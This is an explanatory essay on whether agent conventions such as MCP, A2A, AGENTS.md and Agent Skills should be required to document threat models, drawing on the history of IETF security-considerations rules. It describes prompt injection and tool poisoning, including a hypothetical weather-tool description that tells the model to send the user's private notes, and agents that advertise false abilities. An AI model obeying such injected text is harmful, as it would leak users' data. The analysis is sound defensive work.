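# Should agent interoperability conventions be required to document threat models?

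## What are agent conventions, and what is a threat model?

Agent interoperability conventions, or agent conventions for short, are shared protocols and file formats that let AI agents from different makers use the same tools, instructions or partner agents. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), AGENTS.md and Agent Skills, none of them much more than two years old. A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, from whom, and which attacks remain possible once its defences are in place. Since 1993, every internet standards document has had to discuss security. Whether agent conventions should face a similar but stricter requirement to document a threat model depends partly on how agents work and on what a document can control.

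### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own produces only text. When a user brings it a practical task, it can suggest steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email, as Rafael Granados describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take those steps itself. Coding agents, for instance, edit files, run commands and test their changes. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) reports that developers now give them tasks lasting hours, and that some agents work for days with nobody watching each step.

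To act, the model needs connections to other software. Without a common format, every pairing of a model with a tool needs its own connector, so N models and M tools need N × M connectors. With a shared protocol, each model and each tool implements the format once, for a total of N + M implementations. Ten models and a hundred tools would need 110 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes the need for N × M connectors as the problem that MCP addresses.

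MCP is a tool-use protocol, a convention by which an agent finds and calls outside software. It divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a coding tool. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and controls what the agent may connect to. The host creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server offers the tools, and it may be a small program on the user's machine or a remote service that a stranger operates.

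Suppose someone asks an agent about the weather in New York, which is similar to the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server replies with a tool named get_weather, a one-line description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's inputs. Here the only required input is a location, given as text. The host gives the model this information along with the user's question. The model selects the tool and fills in "New York". The client sends the server a call containing the tool's name and the location, and the server looks up the weather and replies in text that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes the result to the model, which writes an answer for the user. The protocol lets the model find and invoke tools by itself. It recommends, but does not strictly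 require, that a person be able to refuse a call.

In this exchange, the model reads two pieces of text that somebody else wrote, the tool's description and its result. Each crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing such boundaries and states the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the conversation from the server but does much less to control what the server adds to the text the model reads.

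### Who started the four conventions, and who uses them

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers built MCP at the AI company Anthropic, which released it as open source in November 2024. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body under the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the thirty days to November 23, 2026, compared with a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls track use more closely, and *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (AAIF, 2026) reports 98 times as many MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 as in January.

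A2A connects agents to other agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, authenticates itself and delegates a task. The first agent carries out the task without revealing its internal reasoning or the tools it uses. Lotfi and colleagues call this opacity a central design principle of the protocol. It lets competing firms cooperate without exposing their methods, but it also prevents the delegating agent from checking what happens to its data. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the convention joined AAIF in August 2026 with the backing of over 150 organisations.

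AGENTS.md is far simpler. It is an instruction file, a text file in a software project's folder that an agent reads as guidance on how to act. OpenAI created it to give Codex, its coding agent, a predictable place to find each project's build steps, coding conventions and tests. The format has no schema or required fields, and other makers adopted it without a committee vote (Griffiths, 2026, *Measuring AGENTS.md*). AAIF now maintains it. By Sharma's count, the number of AGENTS.md files on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026. In a sample of 1,000 GitHub projects, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found the file in 50.0% of the more popular group and 31.6% of the less popular one. Anthropic's Claude Code natively reads a similar file, CLAUDE.md, which appeared in 40.4% and 24.6% of those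 groups, respectively.

Agent Skills, which Anthropic announced in October 2025, packages instructions for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description. The agent loads the name and description of every skill it has. When a request seems to match one, the agent loads the rest of that file, and after that any documents or scripts the file points to. Some skills therefore contain programs the agent can run. The convention joined AAIF in October 2026, when Jones reported in *Agent Skills* that it had support from more than 70 agent platforms, over a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations.

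All four conventions are thus hosted by the same institution, where the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted ten projects in October. They are also becoming more connected technically. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which an MCP server can deliver skills alongside its tools. A remote server can then supply instructions for a task as well as the tools to do it, so an analysis of either convention alone would miss part of what passes between them.

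### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text, which may contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a project's AGENTS.md, the descriptions of a dozen tools and the contents of a web page that one of those tools has just fetched. Developers label these parts and train the model to give some more weight than others. However, the labels are part of the same sequence, and although the model has learned a tendency to follow them, no mechanism guarantees that it will.

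Prompt injection attacks exploit this by getting an agent to follow instructions in text that it reads as data. Florencio Cano Gabarda of the software company Red Hat compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a field of a web form, such as the name field, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. Writing in March 2026, Cano Gabarda found no similar control that reliably separates data from instructions in a prompt. Filters can catch some attacks and tight permissions can limit the damage, but neither eliminates prompt injection.

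In tool poisoning, an attacker places the injected text in a tool's description or output. The weather tool would be poisoned if its description contained, after the line about current conditions, an instruction for the model to include the user's private notes in every call. Each message would still have the right form, so neither the client nor the server would detect anything irregular.

Instruction files fit the definition less neatly, because the agent is supposed to follow their text. Griffiths added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one of two identical copies of a project and ran the same coding agent five times on each. On a loosely specified task, the file cut the median working time by 27%. The test covered only one project and one agent, but a few lines of plain text changed what the agent did, as the format's designers would hope. An attacker who can write to the file can influence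 the agent in the same way. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents treat such files as trusted context by design. Much of the security question for AGENTS.md is therefore who can edit the file, and that question arises before any model reads it.

### The parts of a threat model

A commuter who leaves a bicycle outside a railway station every day wants to protect all of it, including the wheels and saddle. The commuter plans for an opportunist with bolt cutters and a minute or two to spare, but not for a gang with a van and an angle grinder, though one is possible. A hardened lock through the frame and rear wheel defeats the bolt cutters but leaves the front wheel and saddle exposed. The commuter also assumes that the station has fixed its bicycle rack firmly to the ground.

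A threat model is a written account of this. It identifies the assets, the attacker and the attacker's abilities, the assumptions, and which attacks the defences do and do not counter. The danger that remains with the defences in place is called the residual risk. People tend to omit this part, although it is the most useful part for strangers. The owner of a much more expensive bicycle, for example, can read it and see that the same lock will not be enough. Agent conventions have many such readers. A hobbyist and a bank may both connect agents through MCP, with very different things to lose. Given the current state of defences against prompt injection, a candid threat model for any of these conventions would have to list prompt injection, at least in part, as a residual risk.

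Lotfi and colleagues give a technical example of a threat model in their analysis of A2A. Their attacker cannot break standard cryptography, knows the full specification and sends only messages that the protocol permits. The attacker may pose as the agent that delegates a task, the agent that receives it, or an intermediary between them. They exclude the security of the underlying network connection and flaws in particular products. They also make the demanding assumption that everyone has switched on every optional safeguard, so that nobody can dismiss a successful attack as the result of careless configuration.

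Several other kinds of document resemble a threat model and are often used in place of one. Internet specifications must include a security considerations section, which may contain a full threat model or a single sentence. A list of best practices gives implementers instructions. The "Security Considerations" section of MCP's *Tools* page includes such a list for servers: validate all inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls, and sanitise outputs. These four instructions are sound, but an implementer can't learn from them which attacker they are meant to stop, or what that attacker could still do afterwards.

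A security audit, by contrast, is an investigation in which someone examines a specification or product at a particular date and reports the weaknesses found. The auditor needs a threat model first to decide what counts as a weakness. Lotfi and colleagues wrote their own for version 1.0.0 of A2A and describe it as the first structured threat model for the protocol. Outsiders can evidently do this work, but they do it after publication, when other people have already built products on the design.

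### What a document can bind

Security can fail in the specification, in an implementation or in a deployment, and the people who write a convention directly control only the specification. Lotfi and colleagues point out that in A2A, agents describe their own skills and the protocol has no mechanism for verifying those descriptions. An agent can therefore advertise abilities it lacks, and receive confidential data as a result, while following every rule in the specification. This is a specification-level gap, a weakness that remains even when every implementation follows the specification exactly.

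Cano Gabarda's discussion of Agent Skills has examples of the other two. SKILL.md opens with a block of structured text, and the software an agent uses to read this block may contain a bug that can be exploited with a malformed file. This is an implementation flaw, and the fix is to correct the software. A company may also set the permissions on its skills folder so loosely that people who shouldn't have access can rewrite the instructions. This is a deployment failure, because the problem is in the company's settings and not in the format or the software.

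Specifications conventionally use MUST for an obligation, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option. Even a MUST binds only implementers who want to claim conformance, and it has still less force over the people who later install the software and choose its settings. A threat model cannot change this, but it can tell both groups what depends on them by stating what the design assumes they will do, just as the commuter's plan assumes a rack fixed to the ground. These assumptions would make up most of a threat model for AGENTS.md, because a format with no required fields has very little specification in which a gap could occur.

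### What "required" could mean

One possible requirement is that a new version of a specification cannot be published without a threat model. The 1993 rule for internet standards applies at publication, when a publisher separate from the authors can hold a document back. A project that publishes its own specification would have to enforce the requirement on itself.

A foundation might instead require a threat model before accepting a convention. AAIF could, in principle, have asked for one when it accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project in August 2026. This requirement would come too late for the four conventions described here, which have all already been accepted, but it would still apply to new ones.

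A third possibility is to attach the requirement to each change. Anyone who wants to alter MCP writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and the July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) list the main changes by SEP number. For example, SEP-2575 and SEP-2567 removed the opening handshake and the session identifier that linked a client's requests. These changes were meant to let busy services spread their load over many machines, but they also affect security. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to pass back. The *Tools* page advises servers with authenticated users to check on every call that the caller is entitled to use that identifier. Under a per-change rule, the author of a proposal would have to explain such a shift before the maintainers accepted it.

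Finally, the requirement could be a legal one. A legislature or regulator would probably impose it on the companies that sell or operate agents, which could cover implementations and deployments that no specification controls. The conventions themselves would be harder to regulate, because several competing firms maintain them jointly and anyone may use AGENTS.md without permission.

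## How did internet standards bodies come to require security analysis?

A specification must have a section on security to be published as a Request for Comments (RFC). The RFCs are a numbered series that began in April 1969 as informal memos between researchers and now contains the specifications of the main internet protocols. Most come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body whose working groups write drafts in public. Finished drafts go to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists largely of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, and the RFC Editor publishes those the group approves. For its first ten years, the security rule was a single sentence. More detailed guidance followed in 2003 and is still in force, including its assumptions about what an attacker can do.

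### One sentence in a formatting guide

*Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019), a study of 8,437 RFCs, identifies RFC 1060, published in March 1990, as the first with a security considerations section. That RFC, Reynolds and Postel's *Assigned Numbers*, is an 86-page catalogue of the codes that internet protocols use. Its security section reads, in full, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." Other authors soon adopted the heading, although nobody required them to. Even an empty section had some value, because readers could see that the authors had not discussed security.

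Jon Postel, the RFC Editor, made a security section compulsory in October 1993. His memo *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993), published as RFC 1543, is mostly about layout, including page length, line width and fonts. Section 8 requires every RFC to have a section near the end that "discusses the security considerations" of its main protocol or procedures. It does not define "security considerations", list attacks or set a minimum length.

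Postel's own security section shows how little the rule demanded. He wrote that the memo "raises no security issues" and referred the reader to section 6, which is about introductions, so he probably meant section 8. He also reprinted RFC 1149, a 1990 April Fools' standard for carrying internet traffic by pigeon, as a sample of correct formatting. Its security section describes security as "not generally a problem in normal operation" but recommends encryption when the birds fly in "a tactical environment". This met the 1993 mandate as written, and it at least named a setting with a threat and a countermeasure.

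An author who left out the required section still had to get the document past someone with the power to refuse it. Postel's instructions already allowed the RFC Editor to return a memo to its author for more work, and to attach a statement to one that contained "inappropriate or unsafe ideas". Standards also needed the IESG's approval.

RFC 2223, a new edition of the instructions, replaced Postel's memo in 1997. Whitaker and colleagues note that it left the wording on security unchanged. Authors had to discuss security but had no official guidance on what a good discussion should contain.

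### What the 2003 guidelines ask for

Two security engineers, Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver (1999), wrote the first draft of *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. They traced the requirement for a security considerations section to RFC 1543 and gave it two purposes, to make authors think about security while they design and to inform readers of the problems that remain. The final version, RFC 3552, did not appear until July 2003. It listed the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the internet's overall design, as a co-author. The RFC's abstract gives the reason for the guidelines: "Historically, such sections have been relatively weak."

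*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) is 44 pages long, and much of it is a tutorial for engineers who are not security specialists. Rescorla and Korver explicitly do not require a protocol to resist every attack, but they ask its designers to consider as many attacks as possible and tell readers how it handles each one. Some of their instructions use MUST, while others use only a lower-case "should".

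| Subject | What authors have to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks out of scope | Name them and give the reason for excluding them | MUST |
| Attacks in scope | Separate those the protocol resists from those that succeed | MUST |
| Eavesdropping, replay, message insertion, deletion and modification, man-in-the-middle | Consider each one | MUST |
| Denial of service | Identify the potential attacks | MUST |
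| Authentication | Document the assumptions on which its security depends | MUST |
| Reliance on another security protocol | Specify the protections it has to provide | MUST |
| Setting | Cover use across the whole internet, without assuming firewalls | MUST |
| Cryptography | Indicate which data it protects, and in what way | should |
| Residual risk | Describe what users and operators still face after the defences are in place | should |
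| Misuse | Discuss the risks of applying the protocol where it does not belong | should |

The guidelines cover most parts of a threat model, except the assets to be protected. Rescorla and Korver use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have. Oddly, the guidelines only recommend, with a "should", that authors describe residual risk, although this is very useful to strangers. The weaker wording matters less than it might, because an author who lists the attacks to which the protocol is susceptible has already disclosed much of the remaining danger.

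The guidelines also require an author who says a protocol should run over an encrypted connection to specify what that connection must protect and what the combination achieves. Authors cannot assume that a firewall will keep strangers out. Rescorla and Korver give three reasons: people often move protocols from closed networks onto the internet, networks that look isolated may not be, and some attackers are insiders. The first reason applies directly to MCP, whose servers can be local or remote.

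The sample text for a system with a username and password shows the candour expected in explaining what a defence is for and when it will fail. According to the text, an attacker can obtain the passwords by listening to the network or by running a well-known cracking program on the file that stores them, and locking out repeated guesses helps only "to the extent that attackers are impatient."

Rescorla and Korver warn that the IESG will not, in general, approve a standards-track protocol without strong authentication, either built into the protocol or tightly bound to it from a lower layer. An author could therefore describe a weakness fully and still not get the protocol published. Because the IETF has never relied on disclosure alone, it is harder to credit the written security section by itself with any improvement that followed.

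### An attacker who controls the network

RFC 3552 requires every RFC author to consider six attacks by someone with almost complete control of the network. Suppose a customer sends a bank an instruction to pay a plumber £80. The attacker can read the message (eavesdropping), or record it and send it again so that the bank pays twice (replay). He can insert a forged instruction, delete the real one, or modify it so that the payment is £800. In a man-in-the-middle attack, he poses as the bank to the customer and as the customer to the bank.

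Rescorla and Korver assume, however, that the end systems have not been compromised, so the customer's laptop has no virus and the bank's server does what the bank intends. They call protecting anyone after an end system has been compromised "extraordinarily difficult", although they add that a protocol can be designed to limit the damage. The assumption gave protocol designers a problem they could solve, because encryption, digital signatures and authentication work well against an attacker who controls only the network. Sharing one description of the attacker also means that each working group doesn't have to write its own.

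This threat model suits agents poorly. In the weather example, an encrypted and authenticated connection to the server would stop all six attacks. But if the server's operator has poisoned the tool's description, the same connection will deliver the malicious text encrypted and unaltered. The server is an end system, and the standard threat model does not count end systems as attackers. A tool-use protocol's specification could therefore cover every attack on the compulsory list without mentioning tool poisoning.

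However, they would not have fully met the guidelines, because Rescorla and Korver also call for "due diligence" in describing all known or foreseeable risks. One of their own examples goes beyond the standard attacker. To show how a section should look, they took the existing text for SMTP, the protocol that carries email, and added what they thought it lacked, including a discussion of spam. A spammer can use an ordinary mail server and doesn't need to interfere with the network. "From a protocol perspective, spam is indistinguishable from other e-mail," they write, because the difference is almost entirely social. Tool poisoning raises a similar difficulty, as the poisoned message also has the correct form. A careful author could document it under RFC 3552, but would have to look beyond the attacks listed there.

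### Who can stop a document

A MUST in RFC 3552 applies to people who write specifications, not to those who implement them. It can be enforced because other people decide whether a specification is published.

The IETF's *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) includes security considerations among the sections that every draft must have, along with the abstract, introduction and list of authors. Anyone can check that the section is present, but judging its content takes a specialist. The IETF assigns that work to its security directorate, a pool of reviewers who read drafts from every technical area.

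Roca (2024), in *Secdir last call review of draft-murchison-rfc8536bis-12*, includes the security directorate's standard description of its role. The directorate aims to review all IETF documents that reach the IESG, and it writes its comments mainly for the security area directors. Authors are to treat these comments like any other last call comments. Roca judged this draft, which concerns a file format for time zone data, ready for publication. His only comment was a minor one about the draft's brief reference to another RFC's much more detailed discussion of security.

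The directorate can therefore advise on a document but cannot block it. Only the area directors, who sit on the IESG and vote on each document, can do that. A director with a serious objection enters a DISCUSS position, which holds the document until the authors fix the problem or the director withdraws the objection. Security directors raise some points so often that slides for the IETF's 122nd meeting refer authors to a list of them. Authors can check the list before submitting, so the threat of a DISCUSS probably affects many drafts that never receive one.

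This kind of enforcement needs a lot of expert attention. The IETF's *Security Area Open Meeting (saag)* lists two directors for the security area in August 2026. Slides from the IETF's 124th meeting list the area's workload as 298 documents and 9,889 pages, up from 190 documents and 6,641 pages. Volunteers in the directorate do much of the first reading, but somebody has to decide which of their concerns should delay a standard.

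Whitaker and colleagues describe the 1993 mandate as "effectively enforced". They found that security discussion grew after the mandate, though this result depends on how one measures it. We cannot tell from their data how well a similar requirement would have worked in a body where authors approve their own documents.

### DKIM and the dispute over what a threat analysis is

In the summer of 2005, Russ Housley, a security area director, used this power much earlier than usual, before a working group existed. The proposal was DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which lets a domain sign its outgoing email so that the recipient's server can check who takes responsibility for a message. Its supporters wanted the IETF to charter a working group. A few days before the meeting at which they would make their case, Housley told them that he needed an analysis first, and they wrote one in a hurry.

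They and Housley had different documents in mind. Arvel Hathcock, a participant, wrote after the meeting that "threat analysis" seemed to mean two things: the security problem DKIM was meant to solve and the ways someone could attack DKIM itself. Another participant replied in *MASS/DKIM BOF Summary* (2005) that there were plenty of examples to copy, but that even Steve Bellovin, a prominent security researcher who had recommended such analyses, admitted the IETF had never documented what it meant by the term.

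The argument then moved to the IETF's general mailing list, under the subject *What is a threat analysis?* (2005). Michael Thomas, an engineer at Cisco, complained that the IETF was making DKIM's progress depend on a document that nobody had defined. Dave Crocker, who had raised the same problem at the meeting, passed on three questions from Housley. Who are the bad actors? Where are they in relation to the protocol, for example in the middle of the network? What is the protocol meant to prevent them from doing?

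David Hopwood doubted that the answers would add much. He argued that RFC 3552 had already described the attacker, who was much the same for every internet protocol, and that it would be more useful to ask what DKIM was supposed to protect. Another participant thought the hurried analysis had already explained how someone could attack DKIM and what it assumed, and that the sticking point at the meeting had been something else.

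Brian Carpenter, who then chaired the IETF, objected to the suggestion that all this was bureaucracy. He wrote that making protocols secure "isn't a hoop jumping exercise" but closer to a condition of survival. Thomas denied having suggested this and replied that people who invoke a process should be prepared to define it. The two positions are compatible, but Thomas's is more useful to anyone drafting a requirement, because Carpenter's case for security, which nobody disputed, did not help the DKIM team decide what to write.

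When Housley returned from holiday, he clarified his request in a message that Crocker's side circulated to the DKIM list on 17 August, distinguishing more than one kind of threat analysis. Confusion remained in October, when a supporter of the exercise recalled in *Comments on the threats draft* (2005) that the first version had mainly covered threats to DKIM, which was not what Housley wanted. Now a reviewer was asking for the draft to cover those threats too. The supporter, who had favoured doing the analysis before chartering, feared that it was becoming "an impediment rather than a benefit".

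Jim Fenton presented the current version of his threat analysis in Vancouver that November. In his slides, *DKIM Threat Analysis*, he explained that he had written it to help with the chartering decision. It covered who the bad actors are, what they can do, where they are and what they want. He avoided the words "spam" and "phishing", and also "forgery", because people on the mailing list had understood that last word in different ways. By May 2006 the analysis had become a document of the new DKIM working group. *DKIM Threat Analysis* (Fenton, 2006) kept the same four subjects, and the IETF published it that year as RFC 4686, *Analysis of Threats Motivating DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)*.

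A demand from someone able to withhold approval produced a full threat analysis early enough to inform the decision whether to start. Much of the delay came from two ambiguities that the four questions eventually removed. The people making the demand had not said what the analysis should contain, or whether they meant attacks on the protocol or attacks that the protocol should prevent. The second ambiguity would be greater in a requirement for agent conventions. MCP was designed to connect software, not to defeat an attacker, so most of its threats would be attacks that become possible because people use it.

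### The argument that the attacker is out of date

In the 2005 thread, Jari Arkko rejected the idea that the IETF already understood its attacker. If the threat model was so well understood, he asked, "why are we having so many problems?" He accepted that the IETF understood the danger to communication between two parties, but called that picture "often too simplistic". Email, for example, involves users, their mail programs, domains and intermediate servers, each with its own motives and abilities, and some of them may be compromised.

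Fifteen years later Arkko made this a formal proposal with Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin. They set out the general case in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (2020), then suggested specific amendments in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread [sic] model* (2020). There they point out that an endpoint may be compromised or malicious, or may have interests that conflict with the user's. Encryption doesn't protect the user in the last case, because the party at the other end is the intended recipient.

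Rescorla and Korver had assumed that "the end-systems" in an exchange were sound. In their smallest amendment, Arkko and Farrell would assume this only of "the end-system", meaning the one whose designer is reading the guidance. The other parties might be compromised or might act against that system's interests, and the designer should try to limit the resulting damage. In the bank example, the designer of the customer's software could no longer assume that the bank would behave well, and the bank could no longer assume that the customer would.

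A further amendment would ask designers to start with the participants in a system, their roles, and how far each should be able to obtain information and control the others. For a tool-use protocol, this would be a better starting point than the six network attacks because it would lead designers to ask how much control a server should gain over an agent by supplying text to the agent's model.

An expired companion draft, *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, calls the 2003 model important and still valid but insufficient by itself. Some protocols had already gone beyond the guidelines. Arkko and Farrell cite designs in which a stolen key does not reveal earlier messages, and public logs that expose misbehaving certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Such measures do not make a compromised party trustworthy, but they reduce the harm to those who trusted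 it, which is also the most that anyone could now promise about prompt injection.

Dominique Lazanski argued more bluntly in *draft-lazanski-users-threat-model-t*, last revised in January 2023, that the IETF had concentrated on protecting communications for decades while attacks on endpoints and the resulting data breaches had multiplied. That timing is weak evidence that the IETF's priorities contributed to the breaches, because we would also expect attackers to turn to endpoints if the old model had succeeded in making the network harder to attack. Either way, much of the danger is now at endpoints, which is reason enough for the guidance to cover them.

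The best reason for leaving RFC 3552 alone is that thousands of engineers have to use it, most of them with no special interest in security. Arkko and Farrell acknowledged that participants could not spend huge amounts of time on security considerations sections, and they wanted any change to be brief and easy to understand. A guide that covered every way each participant might misbehave would be more accurate, but fewer people would follow it.

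### Failed revisions, and the state of the rule in 2026

The IETF has so far made none of these changes. Nir and Westerlund (2016) had already drafted a full replacement for *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, though they kept its description of the attacker almost word for word. Their draft never became an RFC, and the IETF now lists Arkko and Farrell's amendments as expired too.

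The IAB had meanwhile set up a programme on the subject, led by Arkko and Russ White. Its premise, according to the IAB's *Concluded Program Internet Threat Model (model-t)*, was that both the threats and the way people build and deploy endpoints had changed since 2003. The IAB (2022) closed the programme that September. It said the topic was still important and proposed several ways to continue the discussion, but that any change to policy on security considerations was a matter for the IETF.

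One formal update to the guidelines did succeed. *Security Considerations for Transient Numeric Identifiers Employed in Network Protocols* (Gont and Arce, 2023), published as RFC 9416, covers only the temporary numbers that protocols use to label such things as packets and connections. An attacker may be able to exploit these numbers if they are predictable. The update does not change the guidelines' standard assumptions about what an attacker can do.

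The RFC Editor labels the 2003 guidelines "updated", not "obsolete". The agenda that the IETF (2026) published for its security area's open meeting in March had no item on revising them, although one agenda is weak evidence that nobody is planning a revision elsewhere. The guidance is more than twenty years old, and its best-known critics include people who have worked within the IETF for much of that time. Agreeing that the attacker has changed seems easier than agreeing on a replacement short enough to use.

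The source of the requirement is now uncertain. Toerless Eckert (2026), a participant in the IETF's operations working group, tried to trace it in January. RFC 3552 attributes the requirement to RFC 2223, but the IETF's database marks that document as having no standing in its process. Eckert wondered whether the requirement had become "common law", which each IESG enforces because the previous one did. Nir and Westerlund had instead traced it to RFC 7322, the current style guide for the series. If they are right, the requirement is still among the instructions on layout, where Postel put it. The uncertainty has made little difference in practice, because authors know the IESG will expect the section.

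Eckert's question arose from a dispute over whether to create another compulsory section. A working group had adopted a draft that would require new specifications to discuss how people will operate and manage the protocol. Richard Barnes appealed, arguing that one working group had no authority to impose such a duty on all the others, and that earlier requirements of this kind had come from IESG statements or from documents with broad agreement across the IETF. Mahesh Jethanandani, the responsible area director, denied the appeal a week later. He argued that adoption only started the discussion, and that the whole IETF could comment before publication. If the IETF did not agree to a compulsory section, the draft would have to recommend the section instead of requiring it.

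The security rule itself does not fit Barnes's account of the past, since Postel introduced it in an informational memo about formatting. He could do that because the community was small and everyone trusted him as editor. The effort to add a section on operations has taken his successors longer. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03*, McCall (2026) found on behalf of the security directorate that the operations draft "Has issues". By September the draft had reached its ninth version, *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications*, in which Claise, Clarke and colleagues (2026) compare the proposed section to the one on security but give authors a standard sentence to use when they find nothing new to report. They also say they do not want to hold up a protocol while someone builds the tools to manage it. In October the draft was with the IESG,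 awaiting approval.

### Privacy guidance and the web's approach

The IETF was less strict about privacy. RFC 6973, published in 2013, gives authors a vocabulary for privacy risks and a set of questions, such as which data a protocol exposes and who can link them to a person. The IAB presents it as an addition to the guidance in RFC 3552, but it lets authors decide whether their subject calls for a privacy section. Some include one. The time zone draft that Roca reviewed, for example, had separate sections for security and privacy, although a file of time zone rules might seem to need neither.

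The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises much of the technology in web browsers, puts more weight on questions and conversation. Its *Self-Review Questionnaire: Security and Privacy* asks the designers of a feature, for instance, what information it exposes and for what purpose. Designers submit written answers when they request a review, which specialist groups carry out before the specification advances. The DKIM team had no such agreed list of questions. Web standards also start from a different attacker, because a browser runs code from whatever site its user visits and its designers have to assume that the site may be hostile. An agent that connects to a stranger's tool is in much the same position.

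The W3C has recently begun to add threat modelling to its security work. In January 2026 its Security Interest Group was seeking agreement to publish a first draft of a *Threat Modeling Guide* (W3C, 2026). The guide would be a Note, a W3C document that is not a standard, so it would show groups how to model threats without requiring them to. The group also organises sessions in which people build a threat model together. Simone Onofri (2026), who coordinates much of this activity, reported in March that two sessions in Spain on decentralised identity, which lets people hold and present their own digital credentials, had produced results for a published threat model.

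The group's list also includes agents. By the end of 2025, the W3C had an open work item for a threat model of AI in the browser (W3C, 2025). Later in March, Onofri was organising a session on WebMCP, a proposal for web pages to offer tools directly to a browser's agent. The proposal was still under development, so its designers could act on the session's findings without breaking other people's products.

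## Did the requirement change what specifications say?

After Postel required RFCs to include a security considerations section in 1993, almost every RFC had one, and the sections became much longer and somewhat broader. It is unclear how much of this the requirement caused, because most authors were already including a section. Most of the evidence comes from the study by Whitaker and colleagues, the only one that compares RFCs from before and after the requirement.

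### Six measures of security text

Whitaker and colleagues collected every RFC from April 1969 to August 2018. They compared averages on six measures across three periods: before the mandate, between the mandate and the 2003 guidelines, and after the guidelines.

Three of the measures are whether an RFC has a security section, how many words that section contains, and how many of ten topics it mentions. The topics come from the headings of the 2003 guidelines, and a section counts as mentioning a topic if it contains any of that topic's keywords. The other three are how much security text the whole document contains, what share of that text is in the security section, and what share of the security section is about security.

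| Average per RFC | Before the mandate | Mandate to guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Length of the section, in words | 39 | 170 | 324 |
| Share of ten topics the section mentions | 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.130 |
| Security text in the whole RFC, in words | 319 | 952 | 1,277 |
| Share of that text inside the section | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Share of the section that is about security | 88% | 85% | 83% |

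The changes in the first four rows are statistically significant at both dates. In the last two rows, only the changes after the guidelines are significant.

A minority of very long sections raises the average length. Whitaker and colleagues place a 115-word section from RFC 8342 at the 51st percentile, so a typical section is far shorter than 324 words.

The topic scores were low throughout. Before the mandate, the average section mentioned 0.09 of the ten topics, so at least nine in ten sections mentioned none. After the guidelines, the average was still only about 1.3.

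However, keywords are a crude test of quality. The 2001 revision of the email protocol SMTP had a 1,256-word security section that matched only one topic, authentication. When Rescorla and Korver rewrote that section for their guidelines, the new version matched six. But the existing section they chose as a good example, from a protocol for backup routers, matched only two. Some RFCs also raise few security issues, so an average near ten would be too much to expect. Even so, the guidelines require every author to consider a list of attacks, and an average of 1.3 suggests that many wrote down little of what they considered.

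The keywords also favour later documents, because an author in 1992 could have described an attack sensibly in words that the 2003 guidelines did not use. Some of the rise after 2003 may simply reflect authors adopting the guidelines' vocabulary, although that would itself be an effect of the guidelines.

### Security text outside the section

Authors could have met the mandate by moving security text from elsewhere in the document into the new section. To check, Whitaker and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts paragraphs into "security" and "not security", to find security text wherever it occurred. They used 127,551 paragraphs as training examples, labeling those in security sections "security" and all others "not security". They knew that many of these labels were wrong, but expected the program to learn the general pattern from so many examples.

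They tested it on 1,100 other paragraphs, which two of them had labelled by hand. A paragraph counted as security text if an expert would recognise it as meant to alert the reader to a potential security issue. The labellers agreed well, with a kappa score of 0.742, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The classifier did less well. It found 56% of the security paragraphs (its recall), and 59% of the paragraphs it flagged were about security (its precision). Its overall accuracy was 82%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 78%, because only 221 of the roughly 1,000 usable test paragraphs were about security.

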